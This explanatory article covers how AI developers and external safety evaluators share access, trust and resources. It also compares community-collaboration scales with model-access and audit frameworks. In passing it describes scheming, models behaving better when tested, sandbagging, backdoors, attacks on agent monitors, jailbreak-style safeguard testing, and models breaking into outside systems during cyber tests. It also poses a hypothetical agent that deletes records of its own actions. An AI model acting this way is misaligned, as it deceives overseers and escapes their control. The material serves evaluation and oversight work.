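# Levels of Collaboration Between AI Developers and External Safety Evaluators

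## Developers, outside evaluators and what each needs from the other

In external safety evaluation, an organisation that an AI company does not control tests the company's models or checks its safety claims. Such evaluation mainly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A few developers build these, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Developers also test their own models, and at release they usually publish some of the results in a "system card". Outside evaluators bring specialist knowledge that a developer may lack, and their findings can persuade people who would not trust a company's claims about its own product.

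Developers vary widely in how much they show outside evaluators. Some only talk with them occasionally. Others embed an evaluator in the company with access close to an employee's, an arrangement that Anthropic and OpenAI both turned to in the autumn of 2026. That September, executives of six technology companies signed a voluntary pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Evaluators told NPR that there are no standards for how to do this work or what the reports must include.

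### Who the evaluators are

The field is small, with a few dozen organisations worldwide according to one estimate quoted by NPR. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on course to lose control of their AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. METR is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free tokens, the units developers use to measure model usage. SecureBio, also a nonprofit, tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. Transluce, a third nonprofit, builds software that developers and governments use to oversee AI systems.

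Apollo Research looks for scheming, which is when an AI system covertly pursues aims its makers did not intend. In 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter, though people often class it with the nonprofits. It now offers a monitoring tool for coding agents, according to its *About Apollo*.

Two other evaluators, Irregular and Faculty, are commercial firms. Irregular simulates cyberattacks to test how capable frontier models are as attackers and how well they resist attack. OpenAI has cited its tests in the system cards of several models, according to Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security*. Faculty, a British company of about 400 people, does safety work for OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's institute, according to AI Spectrum India. In January 2026, the consulting firm Accenture agreed to buy Faculty, according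 to Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026).

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government evaluators that test frontier models and develop methods for testing them. The categories of evaluator overlap, since UK AISI is a partner of METR and one of its funders.

Developers have a collective voice too, in the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

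### What evaluators do

Some tests measure what a model can do when someone tries hard to draw out its capabilities. SecureBio, for instance, asks models questions ranging from general biology to practical troubleshooting with biological agents that could be turned into weapons. When a model refuses to answer, the test can't measure its capability, so SecureBio asks developers for versions without safety filters or safety training.

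Other tests look at what a model tends to do without being asked, such as whether it lies or takes on tasks that no one assigned. This is harder to establish, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe no one is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on loss of control, is less pessimistic. He told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems do not cheat on tasks to pursue some long-term goal, but warned that results are hard to apply outside the test.

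In safeguard testing, an evaluator tries to get round a developer's protections, for example by rewording a forbidden request or wearing down a model's refusals over a long conversation. The safeguards must be switched on for this work, so a capability test cannot replace it. When SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it did not systematically assess whether users could get round the model's protections, and it said it was uncertain whether they could. Safeguards also include the systems a developer uses to monitor its own AI agents. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses. METR's *Updates* lists this engagement among many others.

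The remaining kind of work is reviewing a developer's risk report, in which the developer assesses the dangers its models pose and its own safeguards. The evaluator judges whether the evidence supports the conclusions. METR (2025) did this for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and found the evidence reasonably complete and the reasoning mostly clear, with a few problems. METR also examined the redactions, the confidential passages Anthropic cut from the public version, and thought them justified on balance. This kind of review is limited because documents describe the safeguards a company designed, which may differ from the ones it runs.

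The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the developers' own account of outside testing, sorts the work by purpose. In "confirmation", an evaluator checks the developer's tests and reasoning within the developer's own framework. In "robustness" work, the evaluator chooses its own methods. In "supplementation", it lends the developer expertise for internal tests. These differences affect an evaluator's independence, meaning its freedom to choose its questions and publish unwelcome answers without losing money or access. For example, a biologist who designs a test for a company's private use may do excellent work without having any of that freedom.

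### What passes between them

All of this depends on developers and evaluators each providing what the other needs. In one of the broader examples, from February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risk that AI agents inside the companies might start running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes more direct access to non-public information than earlier outside evaluations had involved. The table draws on that exercise and several smaller ones.

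| What passes | Usual direction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Both ways | METR has advised developers on their safety policies |
| Documents | Developer to evaluator | Four companies told METR how they use and monitor AI internally |
| Model access | Developer to evaluator | The same companies opened their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning |
| Computing credits | Developer to evaluator | Developers give METR free tokens for evaluations, research and engineering |
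| Staff time | Both ways | One METR and one Redwood employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's agent monitoring, according to METR |
| Unpublished results | Mostly evaluator to developer | METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies |
| Office space | Shared | METR works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, as NPR reported |

Developers may also pay evaluators. SecureBio asks some for-profit clients to cover the cost of an assessment, discloses this, and never lets payment depend on the result.

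An evaluator can have some of these things without the others. A reviewer can read a confidential risk report without using the model, and a researcher can use free credits on a public model without seeing any internal documents. Some evaluations need no relationship with the developer at all. Of the 22 evaluations and reviews on METR's own list, three had no company involvement. They covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that publish model weights for anyone to download.

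An access level describes how much of a model and its documentation an evaluator may use or see. A level of collaboration is broader and describes how much the two organisations share overall, including people and decisions.

### Three relations of trust

Trust here means expecting, before being able to check, that another party will not misuse what it receives. The developer has to trust first, or at least most visibly, because it hands over secrets. These include technical details, such as a model's architecture, and information that would interest a competitor or a journalist more, such as a release date or an internal incident.

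Evaluators work hard to protect developers' confidential information. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename and lets only the people working on that evaluation see the model's output (METR, 2026). New staff practise deflecting questions from curious friends and colleagues in live mock sessions. They learn that even saying they don't have access to a model can reveal information, because a listener can work out by elimination which models they do have access to.

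The arrangement can still fail because of a single contractor. In April 2026, members of a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, although the company had released the model only to a limited group of testers. Bloomberg reported, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), that they used the credentials of a member who worked for a firm doing evaluation work for Anthropic. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed source but also saw screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said that it was investigating and had no sign that the intrusion went beyond the contractor's systems.

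METR (2026) disclosed that a thief had stolen a key to its account for public models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. Nobody noticed at first, partly because METR's legitimate tests are so large and partly because the credits were free, so METR received no bill. METR believes the thief reached nothing confidential.

A developer relies on the evaluator to run dangerous tests safely as well as to be discreet. In the summer of 2026, models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI broke into outside organisations during cybersecurity tests with Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). The developers pointed to a misconfiguration involving the firm. Anthropic spread the responsibility a little more widely by describing a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet, according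 to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

The evaluator also has to trust the developer to disclose all the relevant information and not to retaliate over a bad report. Developers can fail to keep even small promises. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its model Astra before release, but SecureBio got four. Under the standard that SecureBio and other evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio narrowed its work and said so publicly. It had little other leverage; Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

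Evaluators can check some of this for themselves. SecureBio keeps a private set of test questions that no developer sees and compares a model's scores on those and on the rest. A model that does much better on the questions shared outside SecureBio may have trained on them.

Retaliation is much harder to observe, because an evaluator that worries about losing access can soften its report in advance. METR has been unusually frank about this pressure. In its 2026 exercise, any company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, and METR set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its core assessment. METR attributes these choices partly to its need for good working relationships with the companies, though its summary describes no threat from any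 of them. It stands by its conclusions.

Finally, the public has to trust both sides, though it sees the least of their work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture would supply its first embedded evaluators. Accenture already had a commercial partnership to bring Anthropic's AI tools to large businesses, and the two companies were investing together in a centre to design new products. NPR found that their press releases on the evaluation work did not mention the possible conflict of interest. This omission was a failure of disclosure, regardless of the quality of the evaluators' work.

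Disclosing these ties does not remove them, but it at least lets readers allow for them. METR has stated that free computing and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with developers, and that some people who worked on one evaluation had close personal relationships with company staff. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, thinks some of these ties are unavoidable because people with the right expertise will have met during their careers.

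The three relations also conflict with each other. Strict confidentiality reassures the developer but leaves the public with less to check. Publication rights, meaning what an evaluator may publish without the developer's consent, therefore matter as much as access. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information for redaction but does not let them remove unfavourable findings. In METR's four-company exercise, the companies could redact their own non-public information but had no right to approve the public report as a whole.

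### Whether the exchanges form an order

The cases above only partly fit a single scale of increasing collaboration. Organisations might be expected to start with conversations, which take little effort and commit nobody, and work up to giving outsiders a desk and a staff login, with which they could do real damage. But a developer can let an evaluator review highly confidential documents without giving it model access, or provide generous credits without sharing any secrets. It is an open question whether the forms of collaboration follow one order or several.

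A related question is whether trust must come before model access. The Frontier Model Forum holds that evaluators must show they can handle privileged access responsibly before they receive it. But evaluators can show much of this through security audits and background checks, which a developer can verify with little trust. Access might also come first, with trust developing as tests go well, or a law might compel access between parties that have never trusted each other. To tell these possibilities apart, one has to look at actual arrangements and ask what the parties shared, who led the work, who could publish, how far they trusted each other beforehand and what level of collaboration they reached.

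## The general scale of collaboration: networking, coordinating, cooperating, collaborating

People who run community programmes began ranking forms of cooperation between organisations so that clinics, schools and charities could agree on how closely to work together. In *Collaboration for a Change*, Arthur Himmelman (2002) defined four levels, each adding one thing to the level below. Networking means exchanging information for mutual benefit. Coordinating adds changing activities to achieve a common purpose, and cooperating adds sharing resources. In collaborating, each organisation also enhances the other's capacity by helping it get better at its own work.

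Himmelman's example is a public health department and a neighbourhood health centre that both support young children. When they network, they tell each other what they do. When they coordinate, they also change their opening times so families can use both services more easily. They cooperate once they share resources for reaching people in the neighbourhood, and they collaborate once they train each other's staff as well.

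According to Himmelman, the most common barriers to working together are time, trust and turf. Turf is whatever an organisation regards as its territory, such as its clients, staff, property and budget.

| Level | What it adds | Relationship | Time | Trust | Access to the other's turf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networking | Exchanging information | Informal | Minimal | Limited | None needed |
| Coordinating | Altering activities | Formal | Moderate | Moderate | None needed |
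| Cooperating | Sharing resources | Formal | Substantial | High | Significant |
| Collaborating | Enhancing the other's capacity | Formal | Extensive | Very high | Extensive common turf |

A formal relationship need not involve a contract. Himmelman first mentions written agreements at the cooperating level, and says only some cases require them. Partners who collaborate also fully share risks, responsibilities and rewards.

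The levels are cumulative, so partners who share resources should also be exchanging information and adjusting their activities. Himmelman wrote that no level is better than another. The right level depends on the circumstances and on how far the partners can overcome the three barriers.

The table does not show whether organizations must trust each other before they work together at a given level. A health centre that trusted the department before lending it staff would be in the same row as one that came to trust it because the loan went well.

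### Who leads at each level

Himmelman's table has no column for leadership, but an older scale grades leadership by level. Teresa Hogue's *Community Based Collaboration* (1994), a guide for the Chandler Center for Community Leadership in Oregon, describes five levels. Later authors usually date the guide to 1993. *Measuring Collaboration Among Grant Partners* (Frey, Lohmeier and colleagues, 2006) draws on Hogue and other researchers to create a survey for organisations that share a grant.

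| Level | Leadership in Hogue's guide | Decisions in Hogue's guide | Decisions in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networking | Low-key | Minimal | Each organisation decides alone |
| Cooperation | Facilitative | Complex | Each organisation decides alone |
| Coordination | Autonomous, with a focus on the issue | Made by a central group and subgroups | Some are shared |
| Coalition | Shared | Formal, with all members involved | Every member has a vote |
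| Collaboration | "High" | Equally shared, by consensus | All are made by consensus |

A facilitative leader helps a group work without directing it. Hogue's guide doesn't explain "autonomous" leadership, but a similar chart puts a lead agency in control at the same level. That chart, Michigan State University's *Stages of Working Together* (2003), comes from an evaluation of state grants. It is also unclear what "high" leadership would look like at the top of Hogue's scale. At the top of the Michigan State chart, the partners share leadership, and any lead agency answers to the joint body.

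The survey drops leadership from Hogue's guide and keeps only decision-making. At the cooperation level, Hogue expected complex decisions, while the survey describes partners making all decisions separately. Both mention trust only at the top level, as a feature of full collaboration rather than a condition for starting.

These scales were made for partners with a shared goal, and an external evaluator should not go to the highest level. If the two sides had to reach consensus on every decision, the developer would have a say in the evaluator's conclusions. They can reasonably share decisions about the test schedule, the security rules and perhaps the choice of experiments, but the evaluator must decide for itself what it found and, preferably, what to publish.

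Who leads may also matter less than who set the terms. Himmelman treated this separately from the four levels, contrasting "betterment" with "empowerment". In betterment, large institutions define the problem, invite the community into a process they control and decide when to end it, whereas in empowerment the community sets the priorities and negotiates with the institutions. He thought most coalitions practiced betterment, and warned that institutions find it hard to win the trust of people they excluded at the beginning.

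By analogy, an access programme that a developer designs, runs and can cancel is a betterment arrangement, even if the developer shares a great deal. An evaluator might work in the developer's offices and still have no say over which models it sees.

### The same words in a different order

These scales order the middle levels differently. Himmelman put coordinating below cooperating, while Hogue put cooperation below coordination. *Levels of Collaboration*, a chart from the US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), runs from networking through cooperation and coordination to full collaboration. RHNTC's *The Partnership Continuum* (2025), a more recent American health chart, uses the same order for these two levels.

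Some of these differences are only in the labels. Michigan State kept Himmelman's sequence of actions almost exactly, but called altering activities "cooperating" and the next step, sharing resources, "coordination".

The SAMHSA chart also defines the levels differently from Himmelman. Its cooperating partners support each other's activities without a formal agreement and at little or no risk. Its coordinating partners run joint projects, modify their own activities and share some resources. Cooperation in the chart is much looser than Himmelman's, which requires high trust and may involve a legal agreement.

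Scholars are also inconsistent. Williams's (2015) doctoral thesis in public administration, *Exploring Conceptualization and Operationalization of Interorganizational Interactions*, found several incompatible definitions of coordination. Some scholars define it by how organisations make joint decisions. Another defines it by who takes part, so that working-level staff cooperate, whole teams coordinate and leaders collaborate. Others treat it as a midpoint on a continuum.

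The labels are not very informative by themselves. A developer's announcement that it is "cooperating" with an evaluator could mean a legal agreement and access to secrets, or just friendly emails. It is safer to ask what the two have exchanged.

### A translation for AI evaluation

No one appears to have published a scale of this kind for AI developers and external evaluators. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) comes closest, but it grades only the access and information that evaluators receive. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists ways for AI companies to work directly with each other, including joint safety tests, without ranking them. The translation below is therefore a home-made adaptation of Himmelman's four levels:

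- **Informal contact** (networking): the two sides talk about their work and exchange nothing confidential.
- **Information sharing** (coordinating): they exchange non-public information, and at least one of them changes its plans as a result.
- **Resource exchange** (cooperating): they also give each other the means to do the work, such as model access, computing credits, test questions or staff time.
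- **Joint testing** (collaborating): they plan or carry out tests together, and each comes away better at its own job.

Himmelman's scale fits AI developers and external evaluators imperfectly. Partners at its lowest level, networking, already exchange information and give up little by doing so. A health department, for example, loses nothing by describing its services. But an AI developer that shares a confidential document gives the evaluator access to its turf, which Himmelman did not expect until the cooperating level.

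Joint testing is also a weaker condition than enhancing another organisation's capacity. Two teams could run a test together and learn nothing from each other, and in Himmelman's terms they would only be cooperating. A developer that does learn an evaluator's methods can test its own models better, but it can also prepare them for the evaluator's next test.

### One evaluation at four levels

In this hypothetical example, a nonprofit with several biologists on staff wants to know whether a developer's unreleased model could help someone with little training make a biological weapon.

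The relationship starts with **informal contact**. A biologist meets a member of the developer's safety team at a workshop and they compare published methods for testing biological knowledge. They agree to talk every month or so. Nobody leads, though someone has to arrange the next call. The most likely failure is that nothing comes of the conversations. They could also reveal more than intended, for example if the employee asks detailed questions about a skill that no public model has yet. And the developer might later write that it had "consulted outside experts", even though the expert had seen nothing.

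They move to **information sharing** when the developer sends the nonprofit its internal biology results under a confidentiality agreement, along with a description of its safeguards. The biologists notice that most questions test textbook knowledge and few test troubleshooting, which is where a novice would get stuck. The developer adds questions and repeats the test, and the nonprofit keeps two people free for the month before release. Each organisation still leads its own work.

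The biologists now depend on the developer's choice of documents and have no way of knowing if an alarming result is missing. They also have not used the model themselves, so they can judge whether the reasoning looks sound but cannot check the numbers.

With **resource exchange**, the developer provides a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous questions, computing credits, and an engineer to fix technical problems. The nonprofit contributes its biologists' time and its own questions. A written agreement covers when the nonprofit has access, how dangerous outputs are stored, and what the nonprofit may publish. The nonprofit leads test design, while the developer controls the model and can switch off access.

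Much more can go wrong at this point. The developer might provide a weaker version than the one it releases, or provide it so late that the biologists have to drop half their tests. A stolen password could expose the model or its answers. The nonprofit's questions could end up in the developer's training data, and the nonprofit might soften its report because it relies on free credits.

In **joint testing**, the two sides form a single team. The developer's engineers show the biologists how to get the best performance out of the model, and the biologists teach the engineers to recognise an answer that would really help an attacker. Both groups will be better at testing next time. A small steering group with members from each side leads the work and approves the test plan.

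Then the results come in and the two sides disagree. The biologists think the model gives substantial help, while the developer's staff think a careful reader could find the same material in textbooks. If the steering group works by consensus, the report will either stall or end up vague. Even if the biologists can publish alone, they will be judging a test they helped the developer build, and an outsider may reasonably wonder how critical they can be.

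In Michigan State's chart, collaborating partners prepare for conflict. For an AI developer and an external evaluator, that would mean agreeing before the first test that each may publish its own interpretation of the results.

The nonprofit could reasonably have stopped at exchanging resources. Working in a joint team improved the nonprofit's skills, but it may have weakened its report if the purpose was to give the public an independent answer.

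### Do the features rise together?

The example depends on the assumption that formality, time, trust, turf and shared leadership all increase together. The guides rely on the same assumption without any test of it. Hogue's guide is based on interviews with communities, evaluations of existing collaborations and earlier research. These sources are a fair basis for practical advice, but they do not show that real partnerships fall into five types.

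Researchers have had some success in measuring collaboration as a single quantity. *Conceptualizing and Measuring Collaboration* (2007) used a questionnaire sent to 1,382 directors of organisations in a large American service programme. Its model combined several dimensions of collaboration under one overall factor and fitted the data closely. Williams lists these dimensions as joint decisions, administration, autonomy, mutual benefit and trust, but notes that the results for autonomy, meaning an organisation's freedom to run itself, were inconclusive in several studies. If the dimensions share a common factor, a single score may capture something real, but this doesn't show that partnerships come in distinct levels.

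Williams tested the levels more directly. He drew on the literature to assemble an array that described three of them, cooperation, coordination and collaboration, on about twenty dimensions. He then surveyed staff in NATO and national defence organisations and received 206 usable responses. Each respondent described one case in which their organisation worked with others, including how formal the arrangement was, how the partners made decisions, what resources they committed and how much they trusted each other.

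He used cluster analysis, a statistical method, to group cases with similar profiles. If the usual scale were right, the cases should have formed three clusters: one low on everything, one in the middle and one high.

They did not. When Williams divided the sample in two, one group of 119 cases looked like collaboration, with formal agreements and joint decision-making. The other 87 could not be clearly identified as either cooperation or coordination. Dividing the sample in three gave a more interesting result:

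| Group | Cases | Structure | Trust | Average rating for effectiveness, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | 100 | Formal, with joint decisions | High | 5.76 |
| Informal partnering | 62 | Few formal policies | High | 5.65 |
| Difficult collaboration | 44 | Formal, with joint decisions | Low | 4.50 |

Trust and formal structure do not always rise together. The informal partners trusted each other without building much formal structure, and they rated the effectiveness of their work almost as highly as the full collaborators rated theirs. The difficult collaborators had much the same agreements and joint bodies as the successful ones, but they had low trust, little shared perspective and a greater loss of autonomy. They also tended to have more complex tasks.

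Respondents' answers about whether all the organisations were equal partners, one led or a few shared the lead did not differ significantly between the three groups either. This is a problem for any scale that assigns a style of leadership to each level. A history of working together also did not distinguish the groups. They did differ in whether someone had ordered the organisations to work together. Such orders were more common in both kinds of collaboration than in informal partnering, which was mostly voluntary.

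Williams concluded that the data did not support a continuum. Trust seemed to him to affect how well a partnership worked but to have little to do with its form. When he controlled for trust, most of the difference in results between the groups disappeared.

This is good evidence against defining a high level of collaboration partly by trust, but weaker evidence about the effects of trust. The same person rated both the trust and the results, usually in a single sitting, and someone who is pleased with a partnership will tend to rate both highly. The survey also measured each relationship only once, so it could not show whether trust produced the good results or followed from them.

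There are other reasons for caution. Defence organisations are large bureaucracies used to formal procedures and orders, and Williams expected the findings to generalise poorly. He heard from only one organisation in each relationship, and the survey did not test disputes over turf. He tested a three-level array from public administration research, in which cooperation comes below coordination, so the result bears only indirectly on Himmelman's four levels. No comparable survey of AI developers and evaluators seems to exist, and one would be hard to run with a few dozen evaluators in the world.

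The underlying problem does carry over to AI evaluation, because it is partly arithmetic. Williams used ten dimensions for his clusters, each with three possible values, which allows 59,049 combinations. A scale with three levels describes only three of them. The others matter only if they occur in practice, and in AI evaluation several could. Access compelled by law could be high on formality and turf but low on trust. Two researchers who are old friends might trust each other completely while their employers share nothing. A developer might give out free computing credits but never change its plans because of what the recipients find. It would then be sharing resources without altering its activities, which breaks Himmelman's rule that each level includes those below it.

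The two sides may disagree about their relationship. On the form reprinted in the School Program Evaluation and Research Team's *Levels of Collaboration Scale* (2024), each organisation rates every partner from 0, for no interaction, to 5. If one partner answers 4 and the other 2, both answers may be valid, because the scale measures perceptions. For example, a developer that has opened an unreleased model to outsiders may feel that it has joined a coalition, while the evaluator may feel like a customer because it works to the developer's timetable with a version the developer chose.

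### What the scale is still good for

Williams still thought such scales useful for introducing newcomers to a subject and for organising ideas in early research. They also have practical uses, even if the levels are not natural kinds. SAMHSA suggests using its chart to identify how closely two partners work now and what a deeper relationship might involve. An evaluator could do the same before negotiating with a developer, and might notice that it had asked for model access without mentioning staff time. The survey form can show whether a relationship has changed over a year, provided the same people fill it in.

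MSU's *Levels of Collaboration rubric* (2026), which uses Hogue's five labels, warns that most partnerships will show characteristics of several levels. It recommends choosing the level that comes up most often. This is probably good enough for a community group reviewing its own progress.

The scale could mislead when applied to AI evaluation because its dimensions are not equally important. Suppose an evaluator has deep model access, generous credits and daily contact with the developer's staff, but cannot publish anything without permission. Most of the columns would indicate a high level of collaboration, yet the public would learn only what the developer allowed. Leadership, publication rights and earlier trust therefore need separate entries. The level can serve as shorthand for how much the two sides shared, but not as a measure of the evaluator's independence.

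## Scales of model access and of audit assurance

In the first half of 2026, researchers published three schemes for the outside evaluation of AI. One ranks how much access an evaluator has to a model, another rates what a developer could lose by granting that access, and the third ranks how sure an auditor can be of its conclusions. They are narrower than the general scale of collaboration but much more exact. All three build on a debate, already under way in 2024, about how much anyone can learn about a model just by asking it questions.

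### The case against black-box testing

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) found that, as far as was publicly known, outside audits of the leading closed models had relied mainly on black-box access, in which evaluators entered prompts and read the answers, sometimes guided by a short document about the model.

An evaluator who can only send prompts to a model and read its responses can try no more than a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so the result depends on which ones the evaluator thinks of. A developer that knows the questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw. The evaluator also can't tell whether a dangerous request failed because the model refused it or because a separate filter blocked it. The difference matters because someone who stole the model could run it without the filter.

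White-box access includes the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and its activations, which are the values it computes while processing a prompt. It also includes gradients, which show how a small change to the input or the weights would change the output. With gradients, an evaluator can calculate, rather than guess, which inputs are likely to make the model fail.

Casper and colleagues gave the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user's views. A black-box evaluator could pose as a conservative in some chats and a liberal in others, then compare the answers. Matching answers would show only that the model did not pander in those chats. A white-box evaluator could also check whether the model's activations contain any trace of the user's politics. Finding none would be stronger evidence that the model won't pander in this way, although Casper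 and colleagues acknowledge that methods for reading activations are still imperfect.

"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" also argued for "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results. These materials help an evaluator decide where to look for faults and trace them to their causes.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a mild opposing case. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and lists advantages it has over deeper access: the results reflect how the system would behave in practice, the same test works on models with different designs, and the developer takes less risk. The paper accepts that some audits need deeper access and raises the question of which ones.

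Casper and colleagues compared audit techniques, not finished audits, so they could not say how often deeper access would have changed a verdict. They did weaken the main objection to deeper access, which is that secrets would leak. A developer can let an evaluator run its own analyses on a model through an interface without letting it copy the weights, or can host the evaluator in a secure room on its premises. Casper and colleagues also pointed out that employees may leak more know-how to competitors than auditors do, because developers regularly recruit each other's researchers.

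### Three levels of access

Jacob Charnock and four co-authors turned these distinctions into a scale in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, published in January 2026. They divide access into three aspects: access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. They define three levels, each including the ones below it.

| Level | Added model access | Added information | Time |
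|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Querying the unreleased model, including earlier versions and versions without safety training; reading its written reasoning; switching filters on and off | The model's standing instructions; sensitive topics in its training data; its safeguards and how well they perform; statements about the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Fine-tuning, or further training, on the evaluator's own data; changing how the model selects words; seeing the probability of each word and the filters' responses | Settings and connected tools; a detailed description of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days |
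| AL3 (white-box) | Viewing and changing activations; fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines; inspecting the filters directly | The make-up of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; rules on staff access | More than 20 business days |

Without access before release, an evaluator can test only the public product, by which time harm may already have begun. AL1 lets the evaluator find dangerous capabilities earlier and estimate what the model could do if its safeguards failed. The model's written reasoning can help the evaluator tell whether it was unable to do a task or was holding back. The evaluator still depends on the developer's word about internal results. For example, OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own.

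At AL2 the evaluator can use fine-tuning to draw out abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed. It can also see how a filter responded to a request, which makes weak points in the safeguards easier to find.

AL3 lets an evaluator look for problems that may never show up in ordinary answers. These include backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular input triggers, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The evaluator can also check the developer's published scores against the original transcripts. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. They relied on public information, so they could have missed private arrangements.

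According to the paper, better access reduces both false negatives, where an evaluator misses a real danger, and false positives, where it overstates one. It also gives governments and customers more reason to believe the developer's claims. But the risks grow with access too. Even at AL1, a dishonest evaluator could misuse a version of the model without safety training. At AL2, word probabilities can reveal details of the model's design, and at AL3 an evaluator might be able to reconstruct parts of the model itself. Evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how between them. The work also takes staff time that a developer may not have just before a release.

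Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with temporary accounts, access through an interface, and a named employee who handles the evaluator's requests. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach". Much of their support comes from practices in other industries, which make their view plausible but don't show that the safeguards would work at an AI company.

AL1 is described as leaving too little time to design new tests or repeat failed ones, yet it has the same 20-day minimum as AL2. That figure was chosen to match the EU code of practice, whose standards of "appropriate" access the three levels are meant to fit. Actual evaluations have often been much shorter. Outside evaluators had a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and SecureBio's four days with Astra would fall short of AL1 whatever else OpenAI provided.

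An evaluation can therefore sit at AL2 for model access, AL1 for information and below the scale for time. The scale allows for such mixtures, and for strength in one aspect to partly make up for weakness in another. But extra documents are of little use to an evaluator with no time to read them, and no amount of documentation makes a backdoor easy to find from the model's answers alone. Reports are more useful when they describe access, information and time separately instead of giving only a level.

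### What time and depth are worth

The number of days can matter a lot. Suppose, in an example not taken from the paper, that a model working alone on a computer deletes the record of its own actions in 1 of every 1,000 runs. An evaluator wants to see this happen at least once.

If each run shows the behaviour with probability *p* and the runs are independent, the probability that *n* runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability of catching the behaviour at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose also that the evaluator can complete 150 runs per business day.

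| Runs | Business days | Chance of seeing the behaviour at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | A little over 3 | 39% |
| 750 | 5 | 53% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 95% |

An evaluator with a week would have roughly even odds of noticing the behaviour. If it saw nothing in 500 runs, it could be 95% confident only that the behaviour occurs less often than about once in 170 runs. A behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs could therefore go unnoticed, yet it would occur about a thousand times a day if customers gave the model a million such tasks daily.

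Deeper access can reduce the number of runs an evaluator needs to estimate how often a behaviour occurs. If the behaviour is typing one particular command, word probabilities show how likely the model was to type it, even in runs where it typed something else. The evaluator can estimate the rate from these probabilities instead of waiting for the command to appear. This works less well for a behaviour that can take many forms, such as misleading a user.

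Fine-tuning can also help, by making the behaviour more frequent. If it raised the rate to 1 in 50, the evaluator would have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour within 150 runs, or a single day. This would show that the model had a tendency that fine-tuning could bring out, but not how often the released model would act on it, because the evaluator would have tested an altered version.

More time is useless if a backdoor responds only to a phrase that the evaluator never tries. In the formula, *p* is then zero for every test, so the chance of catching the backdoor is also zero, whether the evaluator does 3,000 runs or 3 million. The evaluator would have to look inside the model or its training data, and might still miss it.

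### What the developer could lose

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, approached access from a security perspective. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) centres on a grid called the Access–Risk Matrix, developed over three online workshops between October and December 2025 with evaluators, AI companies, cybersecurity specialists and policy experts. The project drew on contributions from 39 experts. Google supported it, and the paper includes a disclaimer that the views expressed are not necessarily Google's.

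Each row of the matrix is a kind of access. An evaluator might query a model, read its internals or change them. The evaluator might also see the model's settings, its training data, or the data and results from earlier evaluations. Other rows cover use of the software tools around the model and the hardware that runs it. The paper lists six kinds of access in its summary and seven in most of the text, but the matrix has eight rows because it separates training data from evaluation data.

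The columns are what could go wrong:

- someone steals the model;
- someone learns enough about how the developer built it to make a similar one;
- someone tampers with it;
- someone gets round its safeguards;
- sensitive information gets out by accident;
- an outsider obtains an evaluator's login;
- access continues after it should have ended.

An eighth column covers use of the model to cause real-world harm, which the paper treats as a possible outcome of the other failures.

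They rate the risk in each applicable cell as high, medium or low. A high rating means that this kind of access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. A low rating means that the access contributes only indirectly.

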